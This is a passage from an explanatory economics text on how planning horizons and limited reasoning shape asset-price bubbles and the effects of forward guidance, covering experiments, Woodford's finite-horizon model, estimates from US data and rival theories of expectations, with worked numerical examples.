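The two groups also forecast differently. Among short-horizon participants, 56 per cent made forecasts consistent with trend-chasing, or expecting the last price change to continue at least in part. More than a third of long-horizon participants made forecasts consistent with adaptive expectations. This difference appeared even in mixed markets, where everyone faced the same prices, so weaker feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Long-horizon forecasters also disagreed more with one another, which made it harder for them to coordinate on a trend.

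### How long do investors hold the asset?

Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2021), in *Asset price volatility and investment horizons*, separated the effect of the horizon from the effect of weaker feedback. Their asset was a share that pays an average dividend of 3 when the interest rate is 5 per cent, so its fundamental value, the price justified by its dividends, is 60. Participants advised pension funds that held the share for one, two or three periods, and forecast its price at the end of that time. Apart from a little noise,

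price = 60 + (average forecast − 60) / 1.05^h

where h is the holding period. Investors who hold the share longer collect more dividends and discount the resale price more heavily, so the feedback coefficient falls from 0.95 for one period to 0.86 for three. In an additional version with a three-period holding time, Anufriev and colleagues lowered the interest rate and the dividend. This brought the coefficient back to 0.95 without changing the value of 60.

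They expected longer holding periods to make prices less stable. Suppose the price has risen from 60 to 62, and investors expect each further change to be 80 per cent of the one before. If they hold the share for one period, they forecast 64.9 and the price becomes 64.6. If they hold it for three, they forecast 66.7 and the price becomes 65.8, despite the weaker feedback. If they expect each change to be only 30 per cent of the one before, the price is slightly lower with the longer holding period, at 62.5 instead of 62.6. Earlier experiments had usually found figures above 40 per cent, and some as high as 100.

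Prices fluctuated less with longer holding periods, usually even when the feedback was equally strong. Anufriev and colleagues found that over longer periods, people extrapolated trends much less and disagreed more about future prices. Prices repeatedly exceeded 100 in three of the 35 groups, all with a one-period horizon.

The price history also mattered. Before they began, participants saw ten past prices, which were either fairly steady or swung between 45 and 67. After a steady history, prices stayed fairly stable at every horizon. All three groups with large bubbles had seen the unsteady history. But prices stayed fairly stable in three of the eight groups with that history and a one-period horizon, so a short horizon makes bubbles possible but does not always produce them.

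Experiments in which participants trade for themselves support the same conclusion. In *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, prices converged to the fundamental value when investors kept a share until it matured and collected its dividends. When investors had to sell to somebody else before then, prices were no longer anchored to that value. Hirota, Huber and colleagues (2015), in *Investment Horizons and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets*, also found larger price deviations in markets with only short-horizon investors. They report that, for a share with a given lifetime, the deviations grew as holding periods shortened and the share changed hands more often.

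However, a payoff may have less influence on prices when it is far away. Anufriev and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Razen and others in which a share paid a single dividend at the end of its life. Moving the dividend further into the future could cause bubbles, perhaps because traders paid less attention to it.

Short-horizon markets may also become calmer if they last long enough. In *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2026) ran one-period markets for about 150 periods instead of the usual 50 or fewer. Bubbles gradually became rarer and smaller as participants learned better forecasting rules, although they occasionally returned. In the chicken markets, by contrast, participants moved to a new market with a different true value after at most 60 periods, and bubbles tended to grow from one market to the next.

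## What happens when people plan only a few periods ahead?

People who forecast only from the past ignore a tax cut announced for next year until it appears in the data, whereas people with rational expectations take it into account at once, along with everything else that might happen. *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite* (Woodford, 2018) proposes a model between these extremes, in which households and firms reason carefully about the next few periods and rely on experience for everything later.

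Woodford took the method from programs that play chess and go. Both games have a finite number of positions, so in principle a player could find the best strategy by working backwards from every possible ending. In practice, no person or computer can do this. Programs such as Deep Blue for chess and AlphaGo for go choose each move roughly as follows:

1. Start from the exact position on the board.
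2. Work through the possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, the next moves and so on, down to some depth.
3. Score each position at the end of these sequences with a value function, an estimate learned from earlier games of how good such positions are.
4. Choose the sequence with the best score, allowing for the opponent's replies, and play its first move.
5. When the next turn comes, make a new plan.

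The best programs search some lines of play more deeply than others. Woodford simplifies this by having people look exactly k periods ahead in every direction. A household chooses its spending (C) in the current period and the next k periods to make the following sum as large as possible on average:

**u(C₀) + β × u(C₁) + … + βᵏ × u(Cₖ) + βᵏ⁺¹ × v(savings left at the end)**

As before, u is the satisfaction from spending and β is the weight on each further period. The value function v stands in for all the periods after the plan ends. The household carries out only the first period of the plan and then plans again.

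### Why look ahead at all?

A chess player with a perfect value function could choose the best move by comparing the positions one move away, without looking further ahead. But there are far too many positions for anyone to learn the value of each one, so a program has to score a position by a few features, such as the number of pieces each side has left, using the average result of earlier games with similar features.

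This kind of scoring is quick but misses whatever is unusual about the position. Looking ahead takes those details into account, but the number of sequences to check grows rapidly with each step. So it makes sense to plan in detail for the near future and use the value function after that.

A household can work out what an announced tax cut will do to next year's budget, but it judges what its savings will be worth several years from now by what savings have usually been worth. Woodford assumes that if inflation has been stable for a long time, households value savings as if they will spend their normal income plus the interest on those savings forever. A new policy does not change this value at first, because nobody has experience of the policy. The N-step learners of Branch and colleagues, by contrast, use the same statistical forecasts for the planning period and for what comes after it.

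### Ending the chain of forecasts

The share in the earlier example pays a dividend of 3, so its price is 60 when the interest rate is 5 per cent. The company announces that it will pay 4 from now on. With rational expectations and no bubble, the price jumps to 80. Investors might instead plan only four years ahead and assume that the share will then be worth 60, the price they are used to.

What they will pay today depends on next year's price, which depends on how next year's investors plan. If those investors also look four years ahead, today's investors have to think about a fifth year, then a sixth, and so on without end. Woodford avoids this by assuming that people who plan k periods ahead expect everyone to plan only k − 1 periods ahead next period, k − 2 in the period after that, and so on down to zero. All the reasoning then stops at the same date, and investors can work backwards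 from it:

- With a horizon of zero, they count the coming dividend of 4 and the usual price of 60, so they pay 64/1.05 = 60.95.
- With a horizon of one, they expect to sell at 60.95, so they pay 64.95/1.05 = 61.86.
- With horizons of two, three and four, they pay 62.72, 63.55 and 64.33.

The calculation always ends and gives a single answer, but it rests on a false belief. Today's investors expect a price of 63.55 next year, but next year's investors will look four years ahead again and pay at least 64.33. Households make the same mistake about themselves, since each expects to plan less far ahead next year than it will.

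### When do long horizons lead to rational expectations?

Woodford's general version of this calculation is

**x(k) = M × expected x(k − 1) next period + N × u, starting from x(0) = N × u**

Here x(k) is how far the outcome departs from normal when everybody plans k periods ahead, u is the current shock or policy change, N is the direct effect of u, and M is the effect of next period's expected outcome on today's. In Woodford's full model, x contains both output and inflation, so M and N are matrices. For the share, M is 1/1.05.

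Suppose that x is a single number and that a permanent change directly adds one unit in every period. With k = 4, the total effect today is

M = 0.9: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.10

M = 1.1: 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641 = 6.11

| Planning horizon | Effect if M = 0.9 | Effect if M = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 6.11 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 64 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 1,281 |

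With M = 0.9, the effect approaches 10 as the horizon grows. This is also the constant rational-expectations solution, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. With M = 1.1, the effect grows without limit, but the only constant rational-expectations solution is −10. The effect therefore has the opposite sign from that solution at every horizon.

In the full model, long horizons lead to rational expectations after a permanent policy change if the central bank responds strongly enough to inflation and output. People can learn the equilibrium in Preston's model under the same condition.

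People who plan far enough ahead to cover a temporary change behave exactly as they would with rational expectations. If the change lasts five periods and everything then returns to normal, planning four periods ahead is enough, whether M is 0.9 or 1.1. If it lasts fifty periods and M is 1.1, the effect is 1,164 with rational expectations but still 6.11 when people plan four periods ahead.

Woodford concludes that rational expectations are a reasonable approximation for short-lived shocks that recur often enough for people to know how long they last, provided the central bank responds strongly enough.

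The model can also be used to select among several rational-expectations equilibria. It gives one answer for each horizon, so as the horizon lengthens, its answers can approach at most one equilibrium. For the share, they approach a price of 80 and never a bubble. In the earlier example where a coin toss moved the price only because people expected it to, planners ignore the coin at every horizon. Xie (2019) sees it as an advantage that this approach avoids debates about which equilibrium to select. But the selection depends on the value function. If people had learned to base the value at the end of their plan on the coin, the toss would affect the price again.

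### Mixing short and long horizons

People need not all have the same horizon. Suppose that a fraction 1 − ρ of them plan only for the current period, (1 − ρ)ρ plan one period ahead, (1 − ρ)ρ² plan two periods ahead, and so on. With ρ = 0.5, these groups are a half, a quarter and an eighth of the population. Averaging over all the groups gives

**x = ρ × M × expected x next period + N × u**

The extra ρ appears because people who plan j periods ahead base their decisions on what people who plan j − 1 periods ahead would do next period, and each group is ρ times as large as the group that plans one period less. The economy therefore behaves as if everyone discounted the future more heavily. With ρ = 0.5, a permanent change worth one unit in each period has a total effect of 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82 if M is 0.9 and 1/(1 − 0.55) = 2.22 if M is 1.1.

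This average is finite only if ρ × M is below 1, so when M is above 1, very few people can have very long horizons. Woodford considers this realistic. Xavier Gabaix had derived similar equations by assuming instead that people plan infinitely far ahead but their beliefs are biased towards a simple default.

*Heterogeneity and Monetary Policy* (Woodford, 2021) points out that people with different horizons will generally hold different beliefs even if they all use the same correct model. Each person also assumes that everyone else shares their horizon, so their current income, which depends on spending by people with other horizons, often differs from what they expected.

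### Learning what the end of the plan is worth

Investors who see the share trading above 64 have reason to stop valuing it at 60. Woodford therefore lets people revise their value functions. They cannot simply average what happened to them in the past, because they have never experienced most levels of wealth and never see the whole of an endless future. But each new plan gives them an estimate of what their present position is worth, and they can move the old value part of the way towards it:

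**new value = old value + λ × (estimate from the latest plan − old value)**

The gain λ works as it does in adaptive expectations. If λ = 0.5, the investors raise the value at the end of their plan from 60 to 62.2 after the first year. The price is then 66.0 in the second year, 67.5 in the third and 68.9 in the fourth. Its distance from 80 halves about every six years. The announcement therefore has a small effect at once and a larger one that builds up slowly. In the full model, output and inflation likewise respond quickly to news but also follow a slow trend that depends on past experience.

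Learning does not always bring the economy to equilibrium. In the example with M = 1.1, four-period planners first produce an effect of 6.1. Learning with a gain of 0.5 raises the effect to 11.0 and then 17.4, moving it further from the equilibrium value of −10. Woodford finds the same kind of instability when a central bank holds its interest rate fixed forever.

### Short foresight in games and in saving

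Woodford's model has several forerunners. In *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, Jehiel (1995) studied two players who take turns in a game that never ends. Each player chooses the action with the best average payoff over a fixed number of coming periods and ignores everything later. For example, a shop that looks only at this week may cut its prices to attract customers, while one that looks three weeks ahead also considers how its rival will respond.

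Jehiel's players put no value on what happens beyond their horizon, but their forecasts within it are correct, so the forecasts are still a fixed point, only over a shorter period. Jehiel proved that such an equilibrium always exists if the players have a finite number of actions, and that they then repeat the same cycle of moves. In *Learning Limited Forecast Equilibria*, Jehiel (1998) explains how players might learn to make these forecasts. Short foresight need not make players worse off, since it can lead them to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as Jehiel (2001) shows in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*.

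Models of saving over a lifetime can use the same idea. Suppose a worker earns 100 a year from age 25 until retiring at 65, has no pension, and dies at 85. Savings earn no interest, and the worker wants to spend the same amount every year. A worker who planned for all 60 years would spend 66.7 a year.

Now suppose the worker plans only 20 years ahead, intends to have nothing left at the end of that time, and makes a new plan every year. Through age 45, the plan contains only working years, so the worker spends the full 100 and saves nothing. At 46, the plan includes the first year of retirement, and spending drops to 95. It then falls by 5 per cent a year until it reaches 36 at retirement. The worker retires with savings of about 717, instead of the 1,333 that a lifelong planner would have.

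Lorenzoni (2019), in a *Comment* on Woodford's model, distinguishes a short planning horizon from a short life. Somebody with only 20 years left could make one plan and keep to it, whereas a worker who plans 20 years ahead but lives longer has to cut spending again and again. A value function would help if the worker had learned from older people what savings are worth in retirement. Woodford's households can learn more easily, from their own experience, because they are family dynasties that live forever.

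### How short are the horizons in American data?

In *Short-term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence* (2021), López-Salido, Gust and Herbst estimated Woodford's model on quarterly US output growth, inflation and interest rates from 1966 to 2007. In their main versions of the model, ρ was about 0.5, which means that about half of households and firms plan only for the current quarter, a quarter also plan for the next one, and hardly anybody plans more than two years ahead. If households and firms revise their value functions at different speeds, the estimate of ρ rises to 0.69. The estimated gain was usually a little above 0.1 per quarter, so people revise their value functions slowly.

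López-Salido and colleagues scored each model by averaging the probability it assigned to the actual data over the plausible values of its parameters, then taking the logarithm. Scores closer to zero are better, and a difference of 3 favours the model with the better score by about 20 to 1.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Rational expectations | −753.6 |
| Rational expectations, with spending habits and prices linked to past inflation | −731.0 |
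| The same, but with a weaker effect of expected inflation on spending | −714.8 |
| Mixed planning horizons | −714.6 |
| Rational expectations, with separate trends added from outside | −712.5 |
| Everyone plans one quarter ahead | −710.6 |

The finite-horizon models fit much better than plain rational expectations, partly because they can explain why inflation rose persistently in the 1970s and then fell in the 1980s. Part of their advantage comes from letting the central bank react differently to trends and to short-run movements. Without that feature, the mixed-horizon model scores −725.7.

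The estimated model also gives a realistic loss of output from reducing inflation. If the central bank lowers its inflation target by one point, inflation in the rational-expectations model falls by one point immediately, with almost no loss of output. In the estimated model, inflation falls by only about 0.3 points in the first year, and about 2 per cent of a year's output is lost for each point of lower inflation. This is close to an earlier estimate of 1.8 per cent for Volcker's disinflation.

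However, the scores do not show that short planning explains the good fit. The third model in the table fits as well as mixed horizons, although its people have rational expectations about the whole future. López-Salido and colleagues weakened the effect of expected inflation on spending in that model without deriving the change from people's decisions, so the model describes the data without explaining them. The evidence that people look ahead at all is also modest. If everyone plans only for the current quarter, the score is −718.1, which is worse than for planning one quarter ahead but far better than for plain rational expectations.

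### How many moves ahead do people plan?

Board games allow a more direct test. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had people play a version of noughts and crosses on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and then looks ahead along the most promising lines. Like people, it sometimes overlooks a feature.

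Van Opheusden and colleagues compared this model with 22 alternatives and found that predicting people's choices well required the value function, the search and the oversights. This supports Woodford's combination of planning with a coarse value function, at least for this game.

The best-fitting depth was four to six moves. Over five sessions, 30 players came to look about one move further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 rating points the players gained to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' value functions did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, who started with worse value functions, both planning depth and value functions improved with practice. The study bears on an old debate, described in *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), about whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from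 looking ahead.

These depths do not mean that people make firm plans for six moves. The later moves in the fitted plans are vague, and the estimated depth falls if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. Players' own accounts and earlier studies also suggest smaller depths. Economists also cannot convert moves into quarters, because a player sees the whole board and gets the result within minutes, while a household may wait years to find out whether it saved enough.

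### What the model still assumes

Woodford takes the horizon k as given, but the board-game experiments suggest that it depends on circumstances. In one of them, players with 20 seconds per move looked about 0.6 moves further ahead than players with five seconds. They did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more. Households might similarly plan further ahead when a policy affects them strongly. Economists who used the American estimates of ρ to predict the effects of such a policy would then make the mistake Lucas criticised, because the policy itself would change ρ.

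Instead of assuming a value of k, modelers can ask which horizons would survive competition. Heller's *Three steps ahead* does this for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of uncertain length, in which foresight determines how early a player learns when the game will end. If players can sometimes, but not always, see how much foresight their opponents have, a stable population can contain both players who look one step ahead and players who look three. This shows that short horizons can persist under competition, but it does not provide a value of k for households or firms.

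It is also unclear how much of the model's behaviour comes from a short view of the future. Lorenzoni argues that people's limited ability to think through the effects of one another's decisions is also important. The investors who plan four years ahead consider only the next few dividends, and they also go through only a few rounds of reasoning about what the next buyers will pay. An investor who meant to keep the share forever would not need to think about other buyers, because dividends of 4 a year at 5 per cent interest are worth 80 whatever other people expect.

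Within their horizon, Woodford's planners still know the economy's equations, the central bank's rule and the probabilities of future shocks. They do not need to know how wealth is distributed, but only because the model treats households as alike in ways that make the distribution irrelevant. In an economy like Moll's, they would need that information even to plan one year ahead.

They also assume that everybody with the same horizon reasons as they do. If the farmers in Market B planned this way for a single season, they would all immediately expect a price of 60, because each would solve the price equation assuming that the others were doing the same. Guesnerie's farmers know the same equation but do not assume that the others will forecast as they do, so they cannot rule out a price of 75. A short planning horizon therefore ends the chain of forecasts about later and later periods, but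 it does not explain how people come to agree on a forecast for the same period.

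## Does a limited horizon change what policy announcements do?

A central bank that has already cut its interest rate to about zero can still promise to keep it there for longer than people expected. Economists call this forward guidance. In August 2011, the US Federal Reserve said that rates would probably stay exceptionally low at least until the middle of 2013. Such a promise doesn't change today's rate, so its effect depends on what people think will follow from it. Forward guidance is therefore a good test of theories that differ on how far ahead people look and how well they predict one another.

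### Two equations and a promise

Economists usually study forward guidance with the New Keynesian model, which in its simplest form has one equation for spending and one for inflation:

**y(t) = E[y(t+1)] − σ × (i(t) − E[π(t+1)])**

**π(t) = κ × y(t) + β × E[π(t+1)]**

Here y is total spending, i the interest rate and π inflation, all measured as differences from their normal levels, and E marks what people expect for the next period. The first equation is the Euler equation for the whole economy. People spend more now if they expect to spend more later, or if the interest rate is low relative to expected inflation. The second equation describes firms that can change their prices only now and then. These firms raise their prices when spending is high or when they expect other prices to rise.

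Suppose a period is a year, σ is 1 and κ is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, set β to zero, as Eggertsson and Schüle (2024), in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle is not a Puzzle*, do in their simplest example. Inflation is then always a tenth of y, and the two equations combine into one:

y(t) = 1.1 × E[y(t+1)] − i(t)

The central bank now promises to hold the interest rate one point below normal for T years, whatever happens in the meantime, and then to return to a policy that keeps spending and inflation normal. People with rational expectations work backwards from the end. In the last year of the promise, spending is 1 per cent above normal. In the year before, it is 1.1 × 1 + 1 = 2.1 per cent above normal. Continuing back to the first year gives

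**10 × (1.1^T − 1) per cent**

A five-year promise raises spending today by 6.1 per cent, a twenty-year promise by 57 per cent and a forty-year promise by 443 per cent. A cut also raises spending today by more the further away it is. If the bank lowers the rate for a single year, spending today rises by 1 per cent when that year is now and by 2.6 per cent when it is ten years away.

### Why does a distant cut do so much?

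A household that thinks only about its own budget reacts less to a distant interest-rate cut than to an immediate one. Lorenzoni (2018) shows this in a discussion of a paper by Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning. The household wants to spend the same amount in every year before the cut and less afterwards. If the cut comes later, the household has to pay for more years of extra spending, so it can add less to each year. If interest is normally 5 per cent, a one-year cut ten years away raises spending today by about 0.6 per cent, and one thirty years away by about 0.2 per cent.

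If prices never changed, the total effect in the standard model would be 1 per cent however far away the cut was. The difference arises because each household expects the others to spend more until the cut arrives, which raises its own income and lets it spend more too. If prices do respond, people also expect inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper still. The total effect is then 2.6 per cent for the cut ten years away and 17 per cent for the one thirty years away.

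Lian (2017) describes the same pattern, in which the direct effect of a promise shrinks as the promised action moves further into the future, while the effect of people's reactions to one another grows explosively. A promise about the distant future therefore works almost entirely through what people expect others to do, which critics of rational expectations doubt people can forecast.

### The forward guidance puzzle

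In *The Forward Guidance Puzzle*, Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson (2012) found that such predictions were far too large even for promises of ordinary length. They used a detailed model that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had estimated on American data. In their experiment, the Federal Reserve announces in September 2012 that it will hold its rate at 0.25 per cent until the middle of 2015. Markets already expected very low rates, so the announcement lowers the expected rate at the end of 2014 by only 0.15 percentage points. Yet the model predicts that output will grow at an annual rate of almost 9 per cent in the following quarter. The announcement also raises predicted growth for 2013 from 2.2 to 4.9 per cent.

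Part of this boom occurs because, in the model, the announcement also lowers expected rates long after 2015, especially five to ten years ahead. The 0.15-point figure therefore understates the change in policy.

To find a realistic benchmark, Del Negro and colleagues examined how professional forecasters revised their predictions after real announcements. A typical promise lowered the short-term rate they expected a year ahead by about 0.15 points and raised their forecasts of growth and inflation by about 0.3 points each. In the version published in 2023, Del Negro and colleagues estimate that the effects were 28 times smaller for expected output and 8 times smaller for expected inflation than standard models imply.

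Eggertsson and Schüle reply that the experiment is at fault, because the promise in these simulations commits the bank to ignore any boom or inflation that the promise causes. Suppose the bank instead follows a rule, raising its rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and by half a point for each per cent of extra spending, and announces that it will set the rate one point below this rule in a single future year. Each further year of delay then multiplies the effect of the cut in the two-equation economy by 1.1/1.65, or two thirds, so a cut ten years away has almost no effect today.

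A bank whose rate is stuck at zero cannot follow such a rule when it requires a cut, but it can still raise the rate once a boom begins. Eggertsson and Schüle argue that a pledge not to raise it then would be a radical change of policy, and that nobody had reason to expect this after 2008. If so, the simulated promise was much stronger than the one people heard. This supports the model's calculations, but it leaves open whether people could work out the consequences of the stronger promise if a bank made it.

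### Could low interest rates lower inflation?

The model gives a very different answer if the bank promises to keep the interest rate one point below normal forever. When spending is constant, the first equation requires the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) to be at its normal level, so inflation must also be one point below normal. This is Irving Fisher's relationship between interest rates and expected inflation. The claim that lower interest rates lead to lower inflation is called neo-Fisherian.

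In the example, y = 1.1y + 1 gives spending 10 per cent below normal. The fall is this large because β is set to zero. With a β of 0.99, spending falls by only 0.1 per cent, but inflation still falls by the full point.

As in other models with several equilibria, a permanent promise allows many paths. For example, if spending starts at its normal level, everyone's forecasts come true only if it is 0.9 per cent below normal in the second year and 1.7 per cent below in the third. But inflation ends up one point lower wherever spending starts.

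History also supports John Cochrane, the best-known defender of this view. Japan and then the United States kept interest rates near zero for years without the spiral of rising inflation that older theories predicted. Cochrane also finds it implausible that, in the usual solution, extending a promise from 1,000 quarters to 1,001 has an enormous effect today. He proposes choosing the solution in which distant policy hardly affects the present. In the example, inflation is then one point below normal from the first year of a twenty-year promise and returns to normal gradually after the promise ends. In the usual solution, inflation starts 5.7 points above normal and is exactly normal once the promise ends. People make no forecast errors in either solution.

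Another explanation for the historical evidence is that financial crises may have lowered the normal real interest rate for many years, in which case rates near zero were not especially low. Nobody observes the normal rate directly, so this is hard to settle from the inflation record alone. García-Schmidt and Woodford (2019) reject Cochrane's solution in *Are Low Interest Rates Deflationary?*, and they point out in their 2015 draft that it implies fixing the rate at a different level for one second could change inflation for years.

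### The same promise with less foresight

The table shows the percentage rise in spending in the first year of the promise under several theories of expectations. All the columns use the simplified economy, in which people have to forecast only next year's spending and inflation.

| Length of promise | Forecasts from past data only | Planning four years ahead | Two rounds of reasoning on average | Forecasts shrunk by a fifth per year | Rational expectations |
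|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 1 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| 20 years | 1 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 57.3 |
| Forever | 1 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 8.3 | no single answer |

People who forecast only from past data react to today's lower rate but ignore the rest of the promise. In the next three columns, lengthening the promise never reduces its effect, but the effect has a limit, and a twenty-year promise has nearly as large an effect as a permanent one. The theories produce this result from different assumptions.

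### Thinking the promise through

García-Schmidt and Woodford assume that people believe the bank and know both equations, but have to work out what the promise will do. They start from a simple belief, for instance that spending and inflation will stay normal. Then they ask what would happen if everyone held that belief, and move their belief towards the answer:

**change in belief, per unit of reflection = outcome implied by the belief − belief**

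This is the same kind of adjustment as in E-stability, but it takes place in people's heads before anything has happened. If people stop after an amount of reflection n, García-Schmidt and Woodford call the result a reflective equilibrium. It is equivalent to a population of level-n reasoners whose depths differ and average n. When the average is two, 14 per cent of people do not reason about others at all, 27 per cent go through one round, 27 per cent two, 18 per cent three and 14 per cent more than three.

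Mixing the levels prevents the large swings that occur when everyone moves from one level to the next together. In Market B, a forecast of 40 leads to 90 and then to 15, but if people reason two rounds deep on average, starting from 40, their average forecast is 59.9, almost exactly the equilibrium. García-Schmidt and Woodford think it implausible that people would first be sure that everyone else reasons nine rounds deep and then be equally sure that everyone reasons ten.

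Under a permanent promise, however, reflection leads away from the neo-Fisherian outcome. Suppose people expect spending to be 9 per cent below normal. The implied outcome is 1.1 × (−9) + 1 = −8.9, so they revise their belief upwards, and keep raising it without limit as they reflect further. Only people who start by expecting exactly −10 don't revise their belief. People who start by expecting normal spending also revise upwards, so the promise is expansionary however long they think about it.

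This also explains why the standard model gives contradictory answers. Enough reflection leads to the usual rational-expectations solution when the promise has a fixed length, and a long enough promise has the same effect as a permanent one when the amount of reflection is fixed. But beliefs do not settle when both grow together, so combining a long promise with a lot of reflection does not lead to a permanent-promise equilibrium with low inflation.

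In their 2015 draft, García-Schmidt and Woodford put numbers on this in the full model, with parameters that other economists had chosen to match the Great Recession. For a two-year promise of zero interest rates, an average of two rounds gives an initial rise in output 14 per cent smaller than perfect foresight does, and an average of four rounds makes the difference only about 3 per cent. For a fifteen-year promise, the answers have nothing in common:

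| Average rounds of reasoning | Output in the first quarter, relative to normal | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 times | 10.6% |
| 4 | 3 times | 31.5% |
| Perfect foresight | 78 times | 442% |

These aren't forecasts, since the equations are approximations for small changes. But the figures show that assuming perfect foresight can be a good guide to the effects of a short promise and useless for a long one, even when the same bank makes both to the same people.

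The bank's normal policy matters as well. If it raises its rate by φπ points for each point of inflation and by φy points for each per cent of extra spending, reflection leads to the usual rational-expectations solution provided that

**φπ + ((1 − β)/κ) × φy > 1**

This condition, called the Taylor principle, is also the condition under which long planning horizons lead to rational expectations in Woodford's model. His 2018 working paper misprints it; the sum has to be greater than 1. A central bank that fixes its rate has φπ and φy equal to zero, so it does not meet the condition.

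García-Schmidt and Woodford argue that even a promise of permanently low rates may be too weak to end a severe slump if people reason very little about its consequences, while a long promise could cause runaway inflation if they reason a great deal. They suggest that a central bank unsure how much people reason could promise low rates until prices or total spending reach a target, rather than until a date. People who reason further will then expect a quick recovery and an early rise in rates, while others will expect low rates to last.

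### Limited reasoning and limited borrowing

Farhi and Werning (2019), in *Monetary Policy, Bounded Rationality, and Incomplete Markets*, also use level-n reasoning, but combine it with households that cannot insure against losing income and sometimes reach their borrowing limit. Either feature alone leaves the standard predicted effects of monetary policy intact or weakens them only modestly. Together they weaken those effects strongly, most of all when the change in interest rates is far in the future.

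A simple calculation shows why the two are needed together. With prices fixed and rational expectations, a one-year rate cut that is ten years away raises spending by 1 per cent. People who reason for one round respond to the cut but expect everyone else's spending to stay normal, so they increase their own spending only by the direct effect, about 0.6 per cent. At ordinary interest rates, the direct effect shrinks slowly as the cut moves further into the future, so limiting the reasoning to one round removes less than half the total.

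Now suppose that each household has a 10 per cent chance every year of hitting its borrowing limit, and that nothing after that point affects what it spends today. The chance of getting through ten years without hitting the limit is about 35 per cent, so the direct effect falls to about 0.2 per cent. With rational expectations, the total effect is still 1 per cent. Households that look less far ahead spend more of any extra income at once, and in this calculation their stronger response to income exactly offsets their weaker response to interest rates. One-round reasoners do not expect the extra income, so for them the effect stays at about 0.2 per cent.

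The result matters for the argument over horizons because the households in this model can plan over their whole lives. Borrowing limits make the distant future less relevant to them, and because they reason only to a limited extent about how other people will react, those reactions don't make it more relevant again.

### When people doubt that others are listening

*Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge* (Angeletos and Lian, 2018) keeps people fully rational and drops only the assumption that everybody knows that everybody has understood the announcement. Suppose people receive slightly different impressions of the promise and, being cautious, act on average as if it were 80 per cent of its actual size. They know that others are equally cautious, so on average they think others are acting on only 64 per cent of it. They also think, on average, that others believe people are acting on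 only 51 per cent.

A cut next year affects spending today through one such step, and a cut ten years away through ten. The later cut's effect is multiplied by 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 0.11. The effects of the whole promise add up to the figures in the "shrunk by a fifth" column of the table, if nobody learns more about the announcement as time passes.

The economy then behaves as if people were short-sighted, although each person may think carefully about every future year. Angeletos and Lian use the same reasoning to argue that governments should spend stimulus early, because the effect of distant spending depends more on long chains of beliefs about others. Their explanation is most persuasive for announcements that are new or hard to interpret. When a central bank has repeated a promise for years and visibly kept it, people should have less doubt about what others have understood.

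### Shrinking the rational forecast

Gabaix, in *A Behavioral New Keynesian Model*, gets the same figures from a bias in individual thinking, which he calls cognitive discounting. People expect the future to be closer to normal than it will be, and more so the further ahead they look. If they shrink the expected departure from normal by a fifth per year, a rational forecast that spending will be 10 per cent above normal becomes 8 per cent for next year and 6.4 per cent for the year after.

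In the simplified economy, the equation becomes

y(t) = 0.8 × 1.1 × E[y(t+1)] − i(t)

where E is still the rational forecast. The factor on next year's spending is now 0.88 instead of 1.1. Because it is below 1, the effects of later years fade, and a permanent promise has a single bounded solution, with spending 8.3 per cent above normal. The bank no longer has to satisfy the Taylor principle to rule out other solutions, as long as people are short-sighted enough. In this example, they must shrink forecasts by more than about 9 per cent a year.

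Gabaix keeps part of Fisher's relationship. In a version of the model where people's idea of normal inflation can change, a permanent cut in interest rates raises inflation at first and lowers it in the long run. Pfäuti and Seyrich (2022), in *A Behavioral Heterogeneous Agent New Keynesian Model*, add unequal households and find that policy changes can have stronger effects through people's incomes without bringing back the forward guidance puzzle.

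Moll objects that somebody has to calculate the rational forecast before anyone can distort it, and this objection applies directly to cognitive discounting. The calculation is easy in an economy described by two equations, but not in one with many rich and poor households.

A defender can reply that people could shrink some other forecast instead, such as one from a simple statistical rule. That would remove the difficulty, but the economist would then have to explain where that forecast comes from. If it came only from past data, people would again ignore the promise until interest rates differed from what they were used to.

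### Promises that outlast the plan

In Woodford's model of finite planning, a five-year promise already covers the whole plan of people who look four years ahead, so extending it doesn't raise their spending until the added years are within four years. A twenty-year promise keeps spending 6.1 per cent above normal for sixteen years, until the plan includes the end of the promise. With rational expectations, the boom is instead largest at the start and shrinks every year. If people in Woodford's model also revised their value functions, their boom would grow.

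Woodford concludes that the neo-Fisherian prediction comes from applying rational expectations in a case where they are unreliable. At every planning horizon, a promise of lower rates raises spending and inflation at first. But, as in the share price example, the horizon limits the effect largely because it also limits people's reasoning about others.

Short planning horizons should make government transfers more powerful for the same reason that they make distant promises weaker. Suppose the government borrows to give every household 100, and announces that it will tax each household 163 in ten years to repay the debt with interest at 5 per cent. A household that plans ten years ahead knows it has gained nothing, so it saves the whole 100, which grows to 163 by the time the tax is due. Economists call this Ricardian equivalence. A household that plans only four years ahead takes the transfer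 into account but not the tax. If it values savings at the interest they usually earn, it spends about 5 more every year until the tax is four years away.

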